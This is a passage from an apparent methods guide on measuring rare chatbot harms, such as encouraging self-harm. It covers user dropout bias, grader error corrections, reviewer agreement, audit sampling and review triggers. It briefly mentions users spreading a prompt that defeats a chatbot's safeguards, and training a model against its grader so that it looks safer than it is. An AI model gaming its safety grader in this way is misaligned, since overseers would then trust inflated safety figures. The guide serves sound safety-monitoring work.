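- Every kind of user has some chance of staying. If a company bans everyone who sends a certain kind of message, no similar users remain to represent them.
- The regression for leaving has the right form. A straight-line effect of message count would be wrong if both very light and very heavy users tend to leave.
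- The columns are accurate and up to date. A monthly measure of distress would miss a crisis that began and ended between measurements.

An incomplete correction is usually better than none. In simulations, Xuan and colleagues found that weighting on various sets of variables did better than the unweighted analysis in most scenarios. The exception was a scenario where two factors biased the result in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. For example, suppose lonely users have more incidents and stay longer, while users who make risky requests have more incidents and leave sooner. Correcting for only one of these biases could make the estimate worse.

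Very large weights are a warning sign because they can arise when groups differ greatly and can bias the results (*Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data*). *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* adds that researchers often lack the necessary facts about people who dropped out. A company is better placed than most researchers because it has each user's history up to the last active week, unless the user deleted the account or the record was erased under privacy rules.

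### Joint models

A joint model fits incidents and departures together, with a hidden trait of each user affecting both. One version has two hidden groups of users, each with a constant hazard and a constant rate of leaving. This version would recover both groups exactly and give the correct answer of 199 if it were fitted to the expected numbers in the example.

It would also give 199 for the population whose members all learned to use the chatbot safely, where the right answer is 117. The two populations produce identical logs, so the 199 comes from assuming two groups with constant hazards. An analyst who assumed one group with a changing hazard would fit the data equally well and get 117 for both populations.

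Heckman and Honoré showed in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) that recorded facts can overturn Tsiatis's result under certain conditions, in both proportional hazards and accelerated failure time models. A company should be cautious about assuming proportional hazards, because that assumption did not hold for the strongest predictor in the experiment on models that abandoned correct answers.

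Fitting several joint models with different assumptions is more informative than choosing one, because the spread of their estimates shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

### Worst-case bounds and sensitivity analysis

Without assuming anything about the people who left, a company can calculate the lowest and highest risks consistent with the log. In the example, the log contains 93 first incidents, and 53,216 people leave before week 4 without one. If none of the leavers would have had an incident by the end of week 4, the risk is 93 per 100,000, or 0.09%. If all of them would have, it is 53%.

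This range is too wide to be useful. The bounds differ by the share of users who left. For a rare incident on a product with high turnover, that share will be hundreds of times larger than the risk. If the company has good reason to make the modest assumption that no user's hazard exceeds 410 per 100,000 a week, the upper bound falls to about 0.58%.

A sensitivity analysis instead shows how the estimate changes as the assumed risk for leavers rises. Let *r* be the hazard that leavers would have faced had they stayed, divided by the hazard among users still present in the same week. If *r* is 1, the leavers in the example would have had about 24 first incidents by the end of week 4. The four-week risk per 100,000 is therefore about 93 + 24*r*.

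| Leavers' hazard relative to remaining users (*r*) | Four-week risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93 |
| 1 | 117 |
| 2 | 141 |
| 4.4 | 199 |
| 10 | 334 |

The usual hazard estimate corresponds to the row where *r* is 1. In the example, the true value of *r* is 4.4, averaged over the weeks after people left. A company that wanted to know whether the risk exceeded 150 could report that it does if *r* is above about 2.4, and then discuss whether that is plausible.

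Scharfstein and Robins (2002), in *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring*, adjust for everything measured, then vary the strength of any relationship that might remain between leaving and the event. In related work on patients who drop out of trials, Scharfstein and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values for that strength, treating each as known, because estimating it from the data may be impossible.

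The range is hard to choose. One guide is the strongest recorded predictor of both leaving and incidents. If omitting it from the correction changes the estimate by 20%, an unrecorded factor of similar importance could plausibly change the estimate by another 20%. Kireyev reported a similar check on the refusal results. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor could have overturned the estimate only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal between otherwise similar conversations.

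### Following up people who left

The most direct way to learn about leavers is to contact a random sample of them. This can uncover incidents that the log missed and show how leavers differ from other users, but it can't show what would have happened if the leavers had stayed.

A survey of users who left would need a very large sample if it asked only about incidents. Suppose everyone who left after week 1 of the example moved to an equally risky chatbot. A random sample of 1,000 of them would have only about three first incidents in the next three weeks.

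Asking about risk factors is more efficient. If a short questionnaire could identify high-risk users, the company would find about 250 of them among 1,000 people who left after week 1, but only about 50 among 1,000 who stayed. It could then check which risk group the user in each of the 93 logged incidents belonged to. With similar samples from later weeks, it could estimate the hazard in each group and correct its estimate of the four-week risk.

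A survey of users who left assumes that those who answer resemble those who don't. Someone who left in distress may be the least likely to reply to an email from the company, so the survey could have the same bias as the log. Paying people to respond and contacting them in several ways would help, and the company should report how many never answered.

Records outside the logs can reveal some of the incidents that happen after users leave. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections*, a study of people waiting for liver transplants, counts a death within 90 days of removal from the waiting list as a death on the list. A company could similarly search complaints, support requests and legal claims from a fixed period after each user's last session. These records would include only incidents that someone reported, so they can raise the estimate but can't show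 that the other users who left were unharmed.

*Beyond Her* followed 102 people who used role-play companions for a week, stopped for a week, and then completed another survey. Participants with existing depression, loneliness or anxiety felt some relief while using the companions, but in some cases their depressive symptoms worsened after they stopped. A log that ended with the last conversation would have included the relief but not the later decline. People who leave on their own may fare differently, because these participants stopped when the study required it and the researchers had excluded people with serious mental health conditions.

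## Errors in identifying incidents

The estimates so far assume that the incident column in the user-week table is correct. A company with millions of conversations has to use an automated classifier to fill in most of that column. Because incidents are rare, a classifier that wrongly flags one in a thousand clean user-weeks can produce more false incidents than there are real ones.

### From a flag to a confirmed incident

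In week 4, Dana sends 95 messages, and in one conversation the chatbot encourages her to harm herself. A *grader*, an automated classifier or a language model with written instructions, scores each of her conversations. If any score passes a threshold, the grader flags the user-week. A trained reviewer then compares the flagged conversation with the written definition of an incident, and ideally a second reviewer does the same independently. If they find it meets the definition, the company enters a 1 in Dana's row for week 4.

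A grader's *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of real incidents it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of incident-free user-weeks it leaves unflagged. Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are real incidents. Suppose the true rate is 50 per 100,000 user-weeks and the grader has 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 40 | 10 | 50 |
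| No incident | 100 | 99,850 | 99,950 |
| Total | 140 | 99,860 | 100,000 |

If a grader flags 140 conversations and only 40 of them contain real incidents, its precision is about 29%. Suppose it also misses ten conversations that contain incidents, so the true total is 50. A company that reports every flag as an incident will then overstate its rate nearly threefold. If it reports only the flags that reviewers confirm, its rate will be 20% too low, because nobody reads the ten conversations that the grader missed.

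Lowering the grader's threshold catches more incidents but adds false flags. If sensitivity rose to 95% and specificity fell to 99.5%, the grader would flag 547 user-weeks, and fewer than 9% of them would contain an incident. OpenAI describes this trade-off in a footnote to its October 2025 post. To detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, the company has to tolerate some false positives, much as a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

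The post does not report the precision or recall of OpenAI's system. If the system wrongly flagged 0.035% of users each week, those errors would account for half of the published 0.07% for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods mature, so a different figure in a later post would not necessarily mean that users had changed.

### Correcting the count

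If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can work back from the flags to the true rate. Let *p* be the share of user-weeks flagged and *θ* the true share with an incident. Then

*p* = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

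In the example, *p* is 0.0013995, so the top of the fraction is 0.0003995 and the bottom is 0.799. The result is 0.0005, or 50 per 100,000.

A small error in the specificity can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the company believes that the specificity is 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the same 140 flags give a corrected rate of about 113. If it believes 99.85%, the corrected rate is negative. An error in the sensitivity changes the rate much less. Using 70% instead of 80% gives 57.

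Specificity is hard to measure this precisely. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 incident-free user-weeks and find that the grader flagged ten of them. The 95% confidence interval for that count is about 5 to 18. The corrected rate is about 115 at the low end of that interval and zero at the high end.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels content to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. The team plans its human checks mainly around clean content, because the uncertainty comes from there. In daily use, it reports the uncorrected figure until the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, then applies the correction. In the example here, the false-positive rate is about 70% of the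 measured rate, so a company could not skip the correction.

The error rates also have to be measured on the same unit as the flags. A grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 clean conversations has a weekly specificity of 99.9% for a user with ten conversations a week, but 99.5% for a user with 50. Heavy users will therefore appear to have more incidents even if they don't. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model grader found only about a fifth of the defects in a live system of transaction agents. Its recall was measured by type of defect, but its flags applied to single turns, so the study treats its corrected rates as rough illustrations. In one part of the data the grader flagged nothing, so no formula can recover a rate there.

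### What one false flag does to first-incident data

A false flag distorts a table of first incidents more than a weekly count because it ends the user's record in the table. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% a week, about 5% of people who use the product all year will get at least one false flag, while 2.6% will have a real incident. An analyst who treats every flag as a real incident would remove more users from the at-risk set by mistake than correctly, and would report a yearly risk of 7.0%.

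A missed incident has the opposite effect, since the user stays in the at-risk set when she should have left it. Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021), in *Mitigation of biases in estimating hazard ratios*, combine the two errors for studies of flu vaccines:

observed hazard = sensitivity × *w*(*t*) × true hazard + false-positive rate.

The weight *w*(*t*) adjusts for people who remain in the table after an unrecorded event. It has little effect when incidents are rare, and in the example it is still above 0.99 after a year. Baum and colleagues assume that each person can have the event only once in a season, but a chatbot user can have several incidents. If the grader misses a user's first incident and detects the second, the table will record the second as the first, in the wrong week.

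Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Risk functions with outcome measurement error*, extend the Rogan–Gladen correction to cumulative risk with censoring. In place of sensitivity, they use *a*(*t*), the probability that someone who has had the event by time *t* has a recorded event by then. In place of the false-positive rate, they use *b*(*t*), the same probability for someone who has not had it. The corrected risk is

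(recorded risk − *b*(*t*)) ÷ (*a*(*t*) − *b*(*t*)),

with an adjustment that stops it from falling over time. If each user has at most one incident, *a* is 81.0% and *b* is 5.1% after 52 weeks in the example, and the correction turns the recorded 7.0% back into 2.6%. If the analyst thinks the weekly false-positive rate is 0.05%, it gives 5.7%.

Edwards and colleagues tested their correction method in simulations with both missed and false events. The most flexible version had a larger overall error than no correction at almost every size of the sample of people whose records were checked, up to 5,000. A simpler version, which assumed constant error rates, did better than no correction once that sample reached about 500. A fifth of the people in the simulations had the event within two years, so a company studying much rarer incidents would need a far larger sample.

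False flags also tend to concentrate among particular users. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that false flags were usually on content close to the policy line and rarely on harmless content. A chatbot's false flags will probably cluster among people who discuss suicide or delusions, some of whom are the users most at risk.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10% of users are at high risk, with a hazard of 410 per 100,000, and the rest have a hazard of 10. The grader wrongly flags 1% of high-risk users each week and none of the others, so its overall specificity starts at 99.9%. Reviewers remove the false incidents from the count, but nobody puts those users back in the table. After a year, false flags have removed about 40% of the high-risk users who would otherwise still be in the table. The estimated hazard is then 30 per 100,000, when it should be 43.

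The company can prevent this by grading a user's conversations until an incident is *confirmed* and ending her record only then. *Semiparametric time to event models in the presence of error-prone, self-reported outcomes* (2015) notes that stopping at false positives near the start of a study also loses much of the information the study could have collected.

### How far reviewers agree

All of these corrections assume the reviewers' decisions are correct. OpenAI reports that clinicians who judged whether model responses were desirable agreed 71–77% of the time, and calls this fair reliability. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If a fifth of the responses were undesirable, two people guessing at that rate would agree 68% of the time. The clinicians were rating responses in serious mental health situations, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would disagree about ordinary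 traffic.

Two studies that do adjust for chance agreement reached very different results. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses on eight factors. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was lowest for suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Averaging their scores would not resolve these differences in priorities.

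By contrast, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found a reliability of 0.77 among clinicians who rated 90 simulated conversations. A language-model grader reached 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus. The clinicians had trained together and filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot failed to provide needed crisis resources. Jafari and colleagues also gave their raters a rubric and shared instructions, but asked for scores on five-point scales. The studies differ in other ways, but a company would probably get more consistent labels by asking whether a particular thing happened than by asking how safe a reply was.

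The rule for combining reviewers' judgments can affect the incident count as much as the choice of grader. Suppose three people each read the same 100 flagged conversations. All three see an incident in 20 of them, exactly two do in another 15, and only one does in 25 more. The count is 20 if the company requires a unanimous decision, 35 if it requires a majority, and 60 if one reviewer is enough. The written definition of an incident should include this rule.

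### Combining many machine labels with few human ones

Human reviewers can check only a small part of the log, so the company has to choose which part. Suppose the log covers 10 million user-weeks, the grader has labelled all of them, and reviewers can read 100,000. The table compares five ways to use their work, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes.

| Which user-weeks people check, and how the company uses the results | Standard error of the rate, per 100,000 |
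|---|---|
| Random sample, to estimate error rates for the Rogan–Gladen correction | 13 |
| Random sample, with basic prediction-powered estimation | 10.5 |
| Random sample, ignoring the grader | 7.1 |
| Random sample, with tuned prediction-powered estimation | 6.2 |
| All 14,000 flagged user-weeks and a random 86,000 of the rest | 3.4 |

*Prediction-powered estimation* takes the grader's rate for the whole log and subtracts the grader's average error in the human-checked sample. Here the grader's rate is 140 per 100,000 user-weeks. In 100,000 checked user-weeks, reviewers should find about 100 false flags and 10 missed incidents, a net error of 90, so the corrected estimate is 50. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, as it is in the table.

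For rare incidents, though, the basic version is less precise than ignoring the grader, because the number of grader errors (110 here) varies more from sample to sample than the number of incidents (50). The tuned version, PPI++, gives the grader less weight. It adjusts the reviewers' rate by only a fraction of the difference between the grader's rate in the whole log and its rate in the sample. The best fraction in this example is about 0.29, nearly the same as the grader's precision.

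The last row is a *stratified audit*. Reviewers read every flagged user-week, which confirms the 40 incidents among them, and spend the rest of their time looking for missed incidents in the unflagged ones. They should find about nine in the 86,000 unflagged user-weeks, which implies about ten per 100,000 overall. If most missed incidents score just below the grader's threshold, sampling user-weeks with those scores as a third group would reduce the error further.

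Pinterest samples posts with probabilities that depend on their views and risk scores, then weights each sampled post by one divided by its probability of selection. Dobi and colleagues found that using the risk score raised the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, relying too heavily on the score made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as with moderate use, because a few sampled posts that were unlikely to be selected had very large weights.

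Small audits can also make the result look more certain than it is. A random sample of 5,000 user-weeks would contain 2.5 incidents on average, but it has an 8% chance of containing none. The usual formula for the reviewers' count would then give a rate of zero with a standard error of zero. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which tests a method for choosing what to label next, reports that on a dataset of rare events its confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

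Reviewers are likely to make more mistakes when incidents are this rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied the *prevalence effect*, people's tendency to overlook things that seldom appear. In their field experiment, labelers missed fewer rare cases when their feedback contained a balanced mix of positives and negatives and when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A company could mix known incidents into the unflagged sample to keep reviewers alert and to measure how many they miss. It should also get a second opinion on every incident reviewers find in that sample, because mistakenly marking one clean user-week in 10,000 as an incident would double the estimated number of missed incidents.

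An audit can go out of date, so it needs fresh human labels in every period. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many machine labels with a few true ones at each step, and uses the resulting estimate to raise alarms. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the machine labels are, provided that the human-checked cases are a random sample from the same period.

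### A cheaper stand-in for the grader

Even machine labels can cost too much if a company wants a separate rate for each of many product experiments. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's solution, which uses a cheap classifier that already scores every post. Xu and colleagues divide the scores into ranges. In a step called *calibration*, a language model labels a sample from across the platform to find what share of views in each range belongs to a given category, such as AI-generated images. They then only have to count an experiment's views in each range to estimate its rate.

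Suppose 95% of views in one group have low scores and 5% have high scores, and that 1% of the low-scoring views and 50% of the high-scoring views belong to the category. The estimated prevalence is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%. If a product change cuts the share of high-scoring views to 3%, the estimate falls to 2.47% without requiring new labels.

Xu and colleagues compared this surrogate with a reference estimate, for which the language model labelled posts from each experimental group directly. Three experiments gave these results, with the control group first:

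| Experiment | Reference | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on category 1 | 3.61% → 2.91% | 3.81% → 2.78% |
| Filter on category 2 | 1.32% → 1.01% | 1.36% → 0.87% |
| New menu icon, category 1 | 3.44% → 3.31% | 3.39% → 3.40% |
| New menu icon, category 2 | 1.32% → 1.40% | 1.39% → 1.35% |
| Change to part of category 1 | 3.83% → 3.67% | Down 0.16 points from about 3.8% |

The surrogate found no significant effect of the new icon, as expected. Both the surrogate and the reference showed that the filters worked, but the surrogate's estimate of their effect was about 50% larger. Xu and colleagues write that the surrogate's estimates for the filters all lay within the reference's 95% confidence intervals, but one estimate, 0.87%, is just below the reference's interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. The filters removed posts according to the same scores that the surrogate uses, which may be why it overestimated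 their effect. A company that trains a chatbot to avoid high scores from its grader could overestimate the improvement in the same way.

In the last experiment, the fall measured with the reference was not distinguishable from chance (*p* = 0.31). The surrogate's daily estimates were consistently lower in the treatment group, and a test that counted the days with a fall gave *p* < 0.001. That test treats the days as independent, so if the two groups differed slightly by chance from the start, the same difference would recur every day and look like strong evidence. The same test found no significant difference in the menu experiment, which is reassuring but only one case.

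Across about 300 such comparisons, the surrogate's 95% interval contained the reference estimate 92% of the time, and the two intervals overlapped 96% of the time. Xu and colleagues point out that any error in the language model's labels affects both methods equally. These figures therefore measure how well the surrogate reproduces the language model's labels, which may be wrong.

Using a single calibration also assumes that a given score corresponds to the same probability everywhere. Xu and colleagues expect this assumption to fail between some subjects, because a post with a given score may be more likely to be AI-generated if it is about art than if it is about home decor. Similarly, a chatbot conversation with a given score might be more likely to be an incident for teenagers than for adults, or for model A than for model B. The categories in the table were at least 17 times as common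 as an incident at 50 per 100,000, so a chatbot company would need many more labels to calibrate each range.

### Harm that surfaces late or never enters the log

Recent weeks look safer than they were until slow reviews are finished and late complaints arrive. Suppose 100 incidents happen every week, and the company learns of 40 of them within a week, 70 within four weeks and 90 within 12. A chart drawn today would show 90 incidents for a week three months ago, 70 for a week last month and 40 for the latest week.

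The company can correct recent counts by dividing each one by the share of incidents that usually surface in the time elapsed. If 40% usually surface within a week, a count of 40 after one week gives an estimate of 100. This assumes that delays stay the same. If the company hires more reviewers and therefore learns of 60 incidents within a week instead of 40, the old correction overestimates the total as 150.

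The definition of an incident partly determines how late it surfaces. A reviewer can see at once that a chatbot encouraged self-harm, but Jafari and colleagues note that the consequences of a reply about mental health unfold over months and years. If the definition requires injury to the user, the log may never contain the evidence. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help, because it recovers only the incidents that a reviewer could have recognized in the conversation. If there were 100 harms per 100,000 user-weeks and half left no trace in the log, a perfect correction would still give a rate of 50 per 100,000.

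Missed incidents can cut an estimated risk by about half, as Edwards and colleagues found in a study of 3,764 people with HIV. Careful checking had established 432 deaths, but matching names and birth dates exactly against a state death registry found only 214 of them, so the ten-year risk appeared to be 6.9% when it was 13.7%. Using the checked death dates for a random tenth of the patients, they corrected the estimate to about 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6% to 18.8%. The study is only an analogy for chatbot harm, but it shows that a modest random sample with better information can reveal a large undercount, even if it can't measure it precisely.

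Complaints, legal claims and the other outside records suggested earlier for finding harm among users who left can also test the grader. For each confirmed case, the company can check whether the log contains the conversation and whether the grader flagged it. This gives a rough estimate of the grader's sensitivity, but only for harms that people report. At Pinterest, user reports correlated only weakly with measured prevalence, and Dobi and colleagues note that people don't report content they were looking for. Someone who welcomes a chatbot's support for a delusion is also unlikely to complain.

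### Comparing two periods

Companies often want to know whether a rate has changed, and some grader errors then cancel. If a fixed grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in both periods, subtracting one flagged rate from the other gives

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (*θ*₂ − *θ*₁).

False positives add nearly the same amount to both periods, so they almost cancel when one period's flags are subtracted from the other's. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows this in a study of drug discovery. The difference in flags is also smaller than the true difference, here 0.799 times as large. If the true rate doubles from 50 to 100, flags rise from 140 to 180. Dividing this rise of 40 by 0.799 gives about 50, the true increase.

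False positives don't cancel in a ratio, so flags rise by only 29% when the true rate doubles. A company that tracks percentage changes in flags would badly underestimate the increase. If reviewers remove the false flags, confirmed incidents rise from 40 to 80, and the ratio is correct even though the grader still misses a fifth of real incidents.

Baum and colleagues found in simulations that such ratios can stay nearly accurate even when sensitivity is very low. With no false positives and a vaccine that halved the hazard, records that caught only 4% of infections gave an estimated effectiveness of about 46%. The estimate fell to 30% when most people were infected during the season, because many people still counted as at risk had already had an unrecorded infection. When the records caught 5% of infections among unvaccinated people but 3% among vaccinated people, a vaccine that was 10%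 effective appeared to be 45% effective.

The equivalent danger for a chatbot is a grader that works better on one model's conversations than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but two language-model graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate than Qwen with one grader and 22 points with the other. Both results were worse than the uncorrected ones, and their confidence intervals firmly excluded zero.

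Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model before using the same correction across models, and treating a clear difference as a warning. This check isn't enough for rare incidents. A fall in specificity from 99.9% to 99.85% barely changes the sum, but it raises the number of flags from 140 to 190, and the old correction would then raise the estimated true rate from 50 to 113.

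Estimating error rates separately for each model or period avoids assuming that they are the same, but it takes many labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this with 48 human-checked cases for each of two systems, and the interval for the difference between the systems ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

Replacing the grader can shift the measured incident rate, just as a change in its specificity can. Dobi and colleagues compared several language models with a single human reviewer on test sets labelled by experts. For one policy, the share of violations found was 14 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.6 than for the human, and 4 points higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that switched between these two models would see its measured rate jump that day. Small edits to the grader's instructions, or an unannounced update by its supplier, could have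 the same effect.

Pinterest keeps the same version of its labelling model where it can, records the version with every result, and relabels old samples when a policy changes. A company that has to replace its grader should run both versions on the same user-weeks for a while. Reviewers then need to read only the cases where the versions disagree to learn how much of a change in confirmed incidents comes from the switch.

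Dobi and colleagues distrust any sudden rise until they have rerun the labels and sent the most influential cases to experts, because false positives tend to inflate the estimated rate of rare incidents. A company that monitors harm should check sudden falls just as carefully. If it investigates only increases, it will miss the errors that make its product look safer than it is.

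## Setting a rate that triggers a safety review

A company that counts its incidents accurately still has to decide how high the rate must be before it looks for a cause. The count varies by chance from month to month, and this variation is proportionally larger for rarer incidents.

### Chance variation in a rare rate

The cohort of 100,000 users had 130 first incidents in 259,755 user-weeks, or 50 per 100,000 user-weeks. Counts of rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean, here about 11 incidents. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 109 to 154 incidents, or 42 to 59 per 100,000 user-weeks. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, recommends the Poisson distribution when the denominator is time and the binomial when it is people. The two distributions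 give almost the same result for incidents this rare.

The whole interval lies below 60, so a company with a limit of 60 has narrowly met it. A limit of 55 falls inside the interval, so the company couldn't tell whether the true rate is above or below that limit. If the true rate is 50, the company would need about three times as much data for an even chance of getting an interval entirely below 55.

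The interval allows only for chance, so bias from users who leave can still put the true rate well outside it.

### When the log contains no incidents

If the hazard is *h*, the probability of no incidents in *n* user-weeks is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*nh*) when *h* is small. This probability falls to 5% when *nh* is about 3. If no incidents are seen, the upper 95% bound on the hazard is therefore about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* finds the rule in the medical literature as early as 1975 and notes that it also works for subgroups.

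Showing that a rate is below one incident per million user-weeks takes three million user-weeks without an incident. A product with 900 million weekly users reaches that total in about half an hour, while one with 20,000 needs almost three years. One incident raises the requirement to 4.7 million user-weeks, and two raise it to 6.3 million. Even a product with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing the first three million user-weeks without an incident.

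Establishing an equally low bound for a subgroup takes longer. If teenagers account for 5% of use, three million user-weeks include 150,000 of theirs, and the upper bound on the incident rate for teenagers is 20 per million.

When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they followed, and for how long. For a chatbot, thoroughness is usually the bigger problem. In the earlier audit, reviewers read a random 86,000 of the user-weeks that the grader had not flagged. If they had found nothing, the rate of missed incidents could still have been as high as 3 ÷ 86,000, or about 35 per million. Even with a huge log, a company can't claim a rate below one per million unless people read millions of unflagged user-weeks or it has other strong evidence that its grader misses almost nothing.

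The rule also works only if the event rarely happens without the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, the upper bound on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of patients who did not receive it.

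### Repeat incidents and small regressions

The interval of 42 to 59 counts at most one incident per user. Including repeats, the cohort had 195 incidents, or 75 per 100,000 user-weeks, and treating them as independent gives an interval of about 64 to 86. If five users had all 65 repeats, clustering the standard errors by user widens the interval to about 50 to 100, and we can no longer conclude that the rate is below a limit of 90.

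Clustering by user doesn't help when many users have incidents for the same reason. If someone posts a prompt that defeats the chatbot's safeguards and 30 people try it that weekend, the log gains 30 first incidents from one cause. The company should look for such bursts before relying on the interval.

Having few incidents can also badly bias the coefficients of a logistic regression, even though incidents divided by user-weeks remains an unbiased estimate of a constant rate. Suppose model A has 10 incidents in 20,000 user-weeks and model B has none in 10,000. The best-fitting hazard ratio of B to A is zero, and many programs will print a huge negative coefficient with a meaningless standard error. An exact interval for the ratio runs from zero to about 0.89, so B may be only slightly safer than A. Firth's correction, a common remedy, here amounts to adding half an incident and half a clean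 user-week to each model, which gives a ratio of about 0.1.

The number of columns a statistical model can use depends more on the number of incidents than on the number of rows. A common rule of thumb is one column for every ten incidents, so the cohort's 130 incidents would support about 13 columns, even though it has 259,755 rows. A trigger based on a simple rate, with separate limits for a few important groups, avoids most of this problem.

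### Writing out a trigger

"We will review the product if self-harm incidents exceed 60" leaves almost everything open. A complete trigger has seven parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Hazard of a first confirmed incident |
| Unit | Per 100,000 user-weeks |
| Severity class | The chatbot encourages self-harm, in the judgment of at least two of three reviewers |
| Population | Logged-in adults who use model B in the consumer app |
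| Period | Each block of four weeks, once reviewers have finished with it |
| Limit | 60 |
| Which end must cross | A review starts if the upper end of the 95% interval is above the limit |

Records from self-driving cars show why the rule should specify the population and the unit. California required companies to report how often their test cars disengaged from automated driving and how many miles the cars drove. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies chose different vehicles, routes and conditions, so these rates reflect where a company tested as well as how well its system drove. They recommend starting with the claim or decision, then defining the outcome, exposure, conditions and recording method it needs. A company that does this only after launch may not have logged the exposure.

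Each severity class needs its own limit. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify that an AI system is safe, recommends lower acceptable probabilities for more extreme harms. Lower limits need more data. Under the rule of three, halving the limit doubles the amount of incident-free data needed. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in severe outcomes between driving systems.

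### Which end of the interval must cross the limit

A company can start a review when the lower end of the interval is above the limit, which means the data show the rate is too high. Or it can start one when the upper end is above the limit, which means the data have not shown the rate to be acceptable. The next table gives the chance that each rule triggers a review when the limit is 60 and the log covers 259,755 user-weeks.

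| True rate per 100,000 | Lower end above 60 | Best estimate above 60 | Upper end above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 1.4% | 44% |
| 60 | 2% | 51% | 98% |
| 70 | 50% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 80 | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Acting on the lower end allows more harm. A product with a true rate of 70 goes unreviewed half the time. Acting on the upper end causes more reviews, and even a product with a true rate of 50, which is within the limit, is reviewed 44% of the time.

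With a fixed amount of data, a company could get the same decisions by moving the limit instead. For example, it would start a review at 156 incidents whether it compared the upper end with 70 or the best estimate with 60. The choice of end matters most when the amount of data changes, because less data makes the lower-end rule more lenient and the upper-end rule stricter. With a tenth of the data, a company using the lower-end rule would miss a product with a rate of 90 about 60% of the time, while one using the upper-end rule would review a product with a rate of 30 about half the time.

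In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a model update that worsened performance on one of 32 groups of tasks by slightly more than a set tolerance allowed. A rule that released the update unless a test detected harm let it through in 99.7% of trials. A rule that went by the best estimate let it through in 41%, and one that required evidence that every group was within the tolerance let it through in 2.6%.

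With only one group to test, the no-detected-harm rule let the update through in 93% of trials. The rule did worse with 32 groups because Zhang, Wu and Qian had made each test stricter to limit false alarms, which made real harm harder to detect. A company that tracks incident rates for many kinds of user could make the same mistake. But the demanding rule rejected every update in the team's experiments with real images of handwritten digits, because there was too little data to show that any update was acceptable.

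Drug regulation provides a precedent for using two limits. In 2008 the US drug regulator, the FDA, recommended that makers of new diabetes drugs show before approval that the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio of heart risks was below 1.8. If the interval included 1.3, the company had to run another trial after approval. A drug with an estimated ratio of 1.2 and an interval from 0.9 to 1.6 could therefore go on sale, but its maker had to keep studying it. The FDA later asked its advisers to reconsider these limits, and in 2020 it issued a draft meant to replace the guidance.

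### Looking every week

The table applies to a single check of the data, but a company that monitors a product checks repeatedly. If it tests each week's new data at the 5% level and the true rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

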